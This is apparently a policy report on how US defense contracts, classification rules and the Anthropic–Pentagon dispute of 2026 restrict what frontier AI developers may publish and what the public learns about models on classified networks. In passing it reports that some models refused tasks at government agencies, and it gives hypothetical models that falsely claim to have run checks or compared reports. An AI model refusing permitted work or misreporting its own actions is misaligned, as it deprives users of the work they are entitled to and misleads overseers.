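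Earlier settlements were smaller. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million (Justice Department, *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*), and MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over Army and Air Force contracts (Justice Department, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*). Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million after the Justice Department gave them credit for cooperating.

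Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In May 2025, Raytheon, its parent RTX, and Nightwing, which had taken over a Raytheon cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million in one such case. Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the case covered 29 contracts and subcontracts, and that the former Raytheon engineering director who brought it received about $1.5 million. An engineer who knew that an AI developer's security plan was false would have the same incentive to sue.

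These sums are small for a frontier developer. The settlements all concerned weak security or false statements about it, and none was for publishing without permission. A developer that ignored the release clause would more likely face a contract dispute, a bad performance record or the loss of the contract.

### One test result under three arrangements

Whether the imaginary developer needs permission to publish a summary of its network break-in test depends on how the test came about.

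If a defense contract paid for the test, the company almost certainly needs the contracting officer's approval to publish the result, because the release clause clearly covers a test like this. This holds even if nobody has marked the result as controlled unclassified information (CUI). If someone has, the company must also keep the report on secure systems, and the agency must lift the control before the company can publish the restricted parts.

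The company could repeat the test with its own money, its own simulated network and staff who had not worked on the contract. The new result would not be CUI, but the officer might still argue that it pertains to a related program. Running the test and publishing the result before signing the contract would be safer, since the clause exempts information that is already public.

A joint test is harder to judge because the rules depend on the agreement. If the test is part of a contract with the release clause, the company needs approval to publish any of the result, including its own contribution. But the Pentagon also funds prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that the DFARS generally does not govern. The parties to these agreements write their own publication terms, so the company needs approval only if those terms require it.

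Suppose the agreement lacks a publication clause but requires the company to protect the agency's controlled unclassified information (CUI), which includes the layout of the simulated network and a set of attack scenarios. The company may publish that its model can break into a corporate network if it can leave those details out. If the finding makes no sense without the scenarios, the company needs permission to publish it. Both sides would do better to agree on what can be published before the test, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

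A company that runs a test privately and then sends the result to the Pentagon normally needs no approval to publish the result. The agency may mark its own copy as controlled unclassified information (CUI), for example because it contains proprietary business information, but the company can still publish from its own files. An official could point to the word "possessed" in the CUI definition and argue that the exclusion for private information ended when the agency received a copy. This reading is strained, because the exclusion covers what the company keeps in its own systems. Even if the reading were right, the CUI rules bind a company only through an agreement.

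The company could still give up this freedom by signing a confidentiality agreement when it shared the result, or by putting the agency's comments in its summary. An existing contract for a related program could also limit that freedom if it contained the release clause.

### How far the contract tie stretches

CUI is arguably the widest route to secrecy. The 76,000 businesses that might have needed outside assessments are about six times the number of cleared facilities, although one company can have several facilities. Marking information as CUI requires no finding that disclosure would cause damage, and officials often mark too much. At a House hearing on November 18, 2026, small contractors complained that unclear markings led companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needed protection, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC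 Data Marking*. One witness said the Pentagon's CMMC task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies bearing these costs.

Restrictions on unclassified information in defense contracts may also be the least visible route to secrecy. The Patent Office counts its secrecy orders, but there is no known public count of the papers that contracting officers refuse to release. Some researchers may never request release because they expect a refusal.

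Under current law, these restrictions cover only information tied to a government contract or agreement. Pentagon officials cannot mark a private laboratory's unrelated research as controlled unclassified information (CUI), and a developer can avoid the restrictions by declining the contract. The rules affect a large number of businesses, but many of them make products such as machine parts, so that number is a poor measure of how much AI research is restricted.

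A defense contract can restrict information about more than the work done under it. The release clause extends to "any program related to" the contract, and a developer that sells one general model to everyone may struggle to show that a fault in it is unrelated to the version the Navy uses. Section 1513 would go further by applying the Pentagon's security rules to the method behind a model once the model is purchased. If the eventual DFARS rule covers everything the section lists, a developer may be able to keep its training method unrestricted only by publishing it before selling the model to the Pentagon.

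## Frontier models on classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Several leading American developers have accepted Pentagon contracts, and since 2024 copies of their models have run on classified networks. The developer keeps its own weights and still sells the model to the public, so the commercial model does not become secret. But most evidence of how the classified copy behaves in military use stays on the network, where the public, and often the developer, cannot see it.

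### The deployments

The Pentagon's Impact Levels grade the cloud system that hosts a model, not the model, so one model can run at several levels at once. IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers Secret data. IL7, the top level, is less well defined. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

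| Date | Event | Network | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft offers GPT-4 to intelligence agencies | Isolated Top Secret cloud | None |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce Claude for defense and intelligence users | IL6 | None |
| June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov, and OpenAI launches OpenAI for Government | Classified networks for Claude Gov | None for Claude Gov |
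| July 2025 | The Pentagon now has prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Not tied to one level | Up to $200 million each |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini | IL5 | None |
| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies | IL6 and IL7 | None |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok join GenAI.mil | IL5 | None |

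Announcements have been an unreliable guide to when a model went into use. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov by March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT's arrival on the unclassified platform in February 2026, but users had to wait until the end of August, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing.

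The $200 million figures are ceilings on what the companies could be paid. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the four companies agreed to develop military prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence decisions and general "warfighting". At first only Anthropic, working through Palantir, also had models in the Pentagon's classified workflows.

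The agreements of May 1, 2026 were meant to change that. The War Department named eight companies that would supply "resources to deploy their capabilities" at both IL6 and IL7: SpaceX (whose AI business makes Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. However, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that only some had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company was authorized to run its products on the networks. The list therefore doesn't prove that all eight companies' models were in classified use that spring.

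Better evidence came in September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models after the dispute over limits on military use. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him saying that users of Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. So at least two of the replacements were actually in use. However, Michael had championed the switch, and the public has no independent measurement to check his account against.

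The unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, is far easier to follow. It had more than 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that Pentagon officials plan to extend the platform to IL6 and IL7.

### Copying, updating and watching a model

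An isolated network has no connection to the developer's servers, so even a closed model's weights have to go to the customer.

The public record does not describe any of these deployments step by step, but the main steps can be inferred from how isolated networks work. The developer packages the weights with the software that runs them and any filters that screen questions or answers. Someone checks the package for malicious code and moves it into the network on physical media or through a device that passes files only inward. An operator then loads it onto chips inside the network. The operator may be a cloud company such as Microsoft, a platform company such as Palantir, or the Pentagon itself. Michael said that the May agreements also brought in open-source suppliers. If a model's weights are already public, the Pentagon can download them like anyone else.

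Running a closed model on a classified network puts the developer's most valuable trade secret on someone else's machines. The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI directed the Energy Department to establish the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models, including proprietary ones, into its nuclear testing facilities. That wording suggests neither the engineering nor the legal work was routine in 2024.

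Updates became a point of dispute in Anthropic's lawsuits. The government first claimed that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, then abandoned the claim. The federal appeals court in Washington still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a developer probably cannot alter the copy running on the network, but it does build the next version, which somebody inside must then choose to install.

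This arrangement can delay fixes. If the hypothetical developer stops its commercial model from claiming to have run checks that it hasn't, the classified copy keeps the fault until an operator installs the new version. The developer might not know which version the operator is using.

The least is publicly known about **logs**. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or the others can see more of how their own models are used. The Pentagon has not settled what vendors can see in the long term. On October 27, 2026, Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will cover how vendors get authorization, accounts and network access, and how they might access customer data there.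 The study is due within 12 months, but the deadline may be extended.

### What becomes classified

Once a model runs on a classified network, different pieces of information about it have different legal statuses. The public rules settle some of these statuses, and the others have to be inferred.

| Item | Probable position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's base weights | Private and unclassified | The ownership-or-control test |
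| The copy on the network | Operators handle it as secret because of where it is stored | Inference from normal practice on classified systems |
| Prompts and outputs | Classified if they contain or reveal classified information | The rules on repeating classified information in a new form |
| Fine-tuned weights | Classified if they could reproduce secret training documents, otherwise unsettled | Inference, since the rules do not mention weights |
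| Failure reports | Classified if they reveal an operation, or a weakness that officials have classified | Inference from the categories in Obama's order |
| Usage rules | Partly public, partly withheld | Contract files and company statements |

The second row matters because people who run classified systems normally treat everything on them as secret until someone reviews it. A request to shorten a paragraph about parking permits may contain no secrets, but it stays on the network because nobody has a reason to spend time reviewing it for release.

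There could soon be a great many such records. Users of the unclassified GenAI.mil submitted tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. The Pentagon already has a hard-copy backlog of about 140 million pages, along with high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools for classification decisions, with a first version due within 180 days. Such tools might speed the release of harmless records, but they might also reproduce the habits of the officials whose decisions they learn from.

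Reviewers have good reason to be careful even with routine records. Biden's 2024 memorandum warned that AI systems can extract insights from redacted and anonymized data, and told agencies to consider this when they declassify material. A thousand prompts might each be harmless but together reveal which port or missile a group of analysts had spent the month studying.

**Usage rules** can be hard for the public to see even when the contract containing them is not classified. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's final agreements with AI companies. It received heavily redacted files, including a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not contain it. The government's lawyer confirmed to The Intercept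 that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

OpenAI's denial may well be correct. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement from OpenAI that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The Pentagon describes the purpose of the May agreements as "lawful operational use". Outsiders cannot tell how the contracts reconcile that phrase with OpenAI's three limits, or who decides whether a particular operation breaks them. The redacted text isn't necessarily classified, since agencies may also withhold companies' confidential business information.

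### The 2024 and 2026 memoranda

President Biden signed NSM-25, the first presidential memorandum devoted to AI and national security, on October 24, 2024. President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, 2026, which expressly rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

Neither memorandum orders private developers to vet their foreign staff. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated foreign researchers mainly as an asset. It called their lawful entry and employment a national security priority and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to help bring them in, with "all appropriate vetting". It also told officials to look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies. As a safeguard, it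 asked CFIUS to consider whether a foreign investor would gain access to a developer's training techniques or algorithmic improvements.

Trump's memorandum has no equivalent passage on immigration. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. Support could include help with "personnel vetting", which the memorandum does not limit to foreigners.

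Just Security argues that government help could make it easier for developers to keep foreign employees. Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally disclose the inquiry and let that person request a copy of the report, which is a problem if the report concerns foreign spies. Under a government partnership, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. This might save some careers, but a researcher could also lose access to her own company's model because of a file that neither she nor her employer had read, even though the model was unclassified and she had never applied for a clearance.

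The new memorandum is more demanding about models that the government uses. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval if military missions depend on it. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects such policies to become contract requirements. Agencies must also begin sharing models and data through exchanges that span separate secure networks. If the developer's contract allows it, a version fine-tuned for one agency might therefore spread to others that the developer has never dealt with.

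Some of the policy is secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and NSPM-11 called for a new one within 90 days, or by early September. A developer whose executives lack security clearances might have to negotiate a contract without knowing everything its customer was required to demand.

Commentators disagree about whether the change added or removed restraints. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum professes respect for constitutional rights but does not protect them in substance. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes it as part of a shift toward caution, citing its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. Klare is right that the memorandum contains limits, but they bind officials inside the government, and nobody outside can enforce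 them because by its own terms the memorandum creates no legal rights.

### Whether the commercial model becomes secret

The best argument that a classified deployment could make a commercial model secret starts from NSPM-11's demand for control. Obama's order allows officials to classify information under the government's control, and a contract that forbids the developer from altering or switching off the deployed model gives the government a good deal of control over it.

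That argument works only for the copy of the model, not the model itself. Classification applies to information, and the information in the base weights also exists on the developer's own servers. The developer created it there before the contract and may change it, sell access to it or delete it without asking the Pentagon. The contractor rules support the same conclusion for weights that the company finished training before it saw any secrets.

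Practice is consistent with this reading. GPT-4 stayed publicly available after Microsoft put a copy in its Top Secret cloud, and so did Claude after it reached IL6. There is no publicly known case of officials classifying a commercial model's base weights because an agency was using them.

The developer's position would be more difficult if material from the classified network flowed back to it. Suppose the imaginary developer lets a cloud company run its model at IL6, and cleared engineers correct the model using a few thousand examples written by military analysts. Before using those corrections in its commercial model, the developer would need the government to confirm that they contained nothing classified. A prudent company would leave them on the classified network. Microsoft described its isolated GPT-4 to Bloomberg in 2024 as static, meaning that it could read files but not learn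 from them, which avoids the problem.

The barrier that protects the commercial model from classification also keeps outsiders from learning what people find out by using the classified copy. A model's behavior in military use depends not only on its weights but also on its standing instructions, the documents and tools it can reach, the filters around it and the habits of its users. An outside researcher can therefore test the commercial version thoroughly and still not know how often the classified version invents a source when an analyst asks about a radar site. If the agency uses a version trained to refuse less, even the results of refusal tests may not apply to it.

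GenAI.mil shows, on a small scale, how far a government version can differ from the public product. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, because the platform offered no programming interface and no way to build agents. But the Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. Both accounts may be true of different users or features. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so officials can at least discuss it with a reporter.

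The public learns about classified use in fragments, usually because someone had a reason to disclose them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that the lawsuits over Anthropic's exclusion revealed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government disclosed this because it helped justify excluding the company, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the problems. A researcher would want to know how many questions the model had answered, what the refused ones were about and whether other companies' models refused them too.

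The Pentagon can learn much more. Lauren Kahn, an analyst and former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that access to several models lets users compare their answers, accuracy and speed. On a classified network, the government would own those comparisons, which would show how rival frontier models perform on the same demanding work. Each developer might hear about its own model's failures if it had cleared staff and the agency chose to tell them. It would have no right to hear about a competitor's failures, even though a fault shared by all the models would be the most important one for the public to know about.

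Placing a copy of the imaginary developer's model at IL6 does not change the legal status of any of the four items. Unless a contract clause restricts them, the company can keep its weights, publish its training method, and report its own network break-in test and its own safety finding. Suppose a military analyst then notices that the classified copy says it compared two intelligence reports when it read only one. The company could still warn customers about this fault, which it already knew of, but it might not learn that the fault also occurs in intelligence work, or how often.

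The gap in public knowledge is widest for a model that has no public version. In May 2026, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model while it was still unavailable to the public. The weights were private property, and commercial secrecy kept the model from most outsiders without any official having to classify it. Classification could also cover what the agency did with the model, so only the developer, its chosen partners and the agency had direct knowledge of how it behaved.

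## What it costs a developer to refuse government terms

A developer can avoid the secrecy duties in Pentagon contracts by declining the work, but how free that choice is depends on what the government can do to a company that refuses. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, although that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not what the company could disclose.

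### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

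Companies other than Anthropic also faced this demand. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in an overseas military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.

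On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

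Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two procurement statutes. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Agencies complied within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defense-related clients by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

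### What the two statutes allow

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
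| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from its national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Exclude the supplier's products from its covered information technology, including products that contractors use |
| Safeguards | A written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notice to Congress | A similar finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which Hegseth bypassed by citing urgency |
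| Status of the Anthropic designation in November 2026 | Struck down | In force |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that after Hegseth's finding under section 4713, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as MeriTalk reported in the spring. Hegseth's February 27 announcement had called for a boycott of all business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute supported one.

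### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her view that the Pentagon had "no legitimate basis to infer" that the company might become a saboteur. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

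On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The decision was not a final ruling on the law.

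In her final judgment on August 27, Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo relied mainly on the claim, since abandoned, that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he had not discussed any.

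Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, and the Fifth Amendment by penalizing it without first hearing its side. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of retaliation. Michael, for example, wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made the injunction permanent.

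On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, as the statute uses the word, when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but ruled that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. The majority also thought it was fair enough to give Anthropic prompt notice after the exclusion and a chance to contest it.

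Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The courts split partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, so a designation could fail under the first and survive under the second. That difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about the First Amendment. Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which were worded as attacks on the company's ideology, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 designation. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe that one was retaliation and the other an ordinary dispute over contract terms.

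Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after that ruling, found no further action in the California case.

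### The case for each side

The government mainly argues that officials answerable to the public should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier with a veto over some missions takes part of that decision for itself. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael also told the California court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits only if officials called the company in real time, and few commanders would accept that condition in combat.

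The government also had evidence that Claude might refuse a task, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025. Anthropic could train future versions to refuse more, and testing might not reveal the change because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". The government also argued that its ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products.

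Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly and offered to leave. It could not alter or switch off a deployed copy, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. The two disputed limits were contract terms that the company had no technical way to enforce on the Pentagon's copy. The disease agency had been using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov.

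The black-box argument is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The argument about trained refusals is better, because Anthropic could waive a contract term for a particular mission but could not quickly remove a refusal built into the weights. That is a good reason to buy a different model, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do. It is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for routine tasks in Pentagon work.

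### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. No order against Anthropic under the act is publicly known. To Lin, the threat weakened the government's case because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before officials called the company a danger.

The Act gives officials two relevant powers, though Congress has to renew most of it periodically. Officials can place a priority order, which a company capable of filling it must accept and put ahead of other customers' orders. Willful refusal can bring up to a year in prison. Officials can also demand reports, records and testimony. President Biden used this second power in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

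A priority order would be easiest to defend if it covered the Claude that Anthropic already sells, on Anthropic's usual terms, but Hegseth wanted different terms. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits on Claude's use were regular terms. The government could have answered that the rule concerns matters such as payment, and that unrestricted use of an existing model requires no new product.

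An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would be much harder to defend. It would require Anthropic to make a product it does not sell, and the company could object that the government was dictating the content of its model's responses. No court has decided either question for an AI model. Some lawyers read the Act very broadly. *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, urged Trump to use it to make copyright owners license their works for AI training.

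The Act gives officials no general power to order a company to stay silent. Its confidentiality rule restricts the officials who receive a company's information, and the company may still publish it. Officials could try to impose silence by including the Pentagon's release clause in a priority order. The company would then be bound to secrecy by a contract it had not freely accepted. The Supreme Court stressed in *Snepp* that the former CIA officer had signed his agreement voluntarily, so a court might well hesitate to enforce a compelled promise in the same way.

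### Refusing to keep quiet

Suppose the imaginary developer turns down a Pentagon contract because the release clause would let officials block publication of its network break-in test. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and neither ruling limits that. Losing the contract would be serious for a startup that depends on military work, and much less serious for a developer with millions of commercial customers. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown during the dispute, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures.

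An exclusion under section 4713 would be harder to justify than it was for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit relied on training that changed what Claude would do, and a plan to publish a test result does not change how a model works. But the statute also covers the risk that someone may "extract data". Officials would have a plausible argument if the developer insisted on collecting records of military use and publishing what they showed, but a poor one if it wanted to publish only its own tests.

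The California ruling makes the harshest measures harder to repeat. A developer threatened with a government-wide ban or a boycott by all defense contractors could cite it, along with the government's concession that the boycott had no statutory basis. Lin's reading of section 3252 would also help a company that openly refused a confidentiality clause. But her injunction protects only Anthropic, and other judges do not have to follow her reasoning.

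Courts have not tested some forms of pressure. Officials could threaten a developer with a priority order, or with an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and the developer might give in before any judge considered whether the threat was lawful.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes retaliation harder to prove. A company that rejects a contract term usually explains why, and officials can then say they acted on the rejection and not on the explanation. The developer would have good reason to refuse quietly. It would keep its right to publish the break-in test, but the public might never learn that the Pentagon had asked for the power to block publication.

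## Classified tests and the unpublished review of new models

Even a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon may show its newest model to the government before release. Since June 2026 the government has had a formal, voluntary system for this, built around a classified test of how well a model can attack computer networks. The rules for taking part are unclassified, but the White House has shown them only to selected companies, so most developers do not know what they would be agreeing to.

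### What the June order set up

President Trump created the system in section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order he signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things.

They had to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both.

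The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organizations that receive the model early, and can help choose those partners. Under the order, this period ends when the partners receive the model, not at public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer.

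The government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, but the order does not say whom they bind. The most natural reading is that they restrict officials, who would be handling a company's most valuable secret, though the framework could also apply them to the developer.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This statement protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to section 3 and the order leaves agencies' other powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department could still restrict two Anthropic models by export letter. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most competitors have joined.

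The time limit is also vague. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. The order's terms would let a developer release the model after the 30 days even if officials had not finished.

### Classified or merely unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, which the White House said officials had finished by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get its details. An official told Axios that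 the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The distinction has legal consequences. An official who leaked the threshold could lose his clearance and face prosecution. An executive who described the framework to a reporter would probably break no secrecy law, though she might breach a confidentiality agreement she had signed.

Anyone can also request the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials would need a reason other than classification to refuse. Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that such requests cannot obtain the test criteria or the results. That is probably right about the benchmark, but the framework is a different kind of document. On September 3, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit over the framework in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump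 admin could be using AI framework* and named the advocacy group Protect Democracy among the framework's critics. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Who has seen the framework

The White House briefed companies on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room.

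Reports also differ on what the largest developers knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the briefing that the same companies had not seen the details. Both could be true if the three had seen only an early version.

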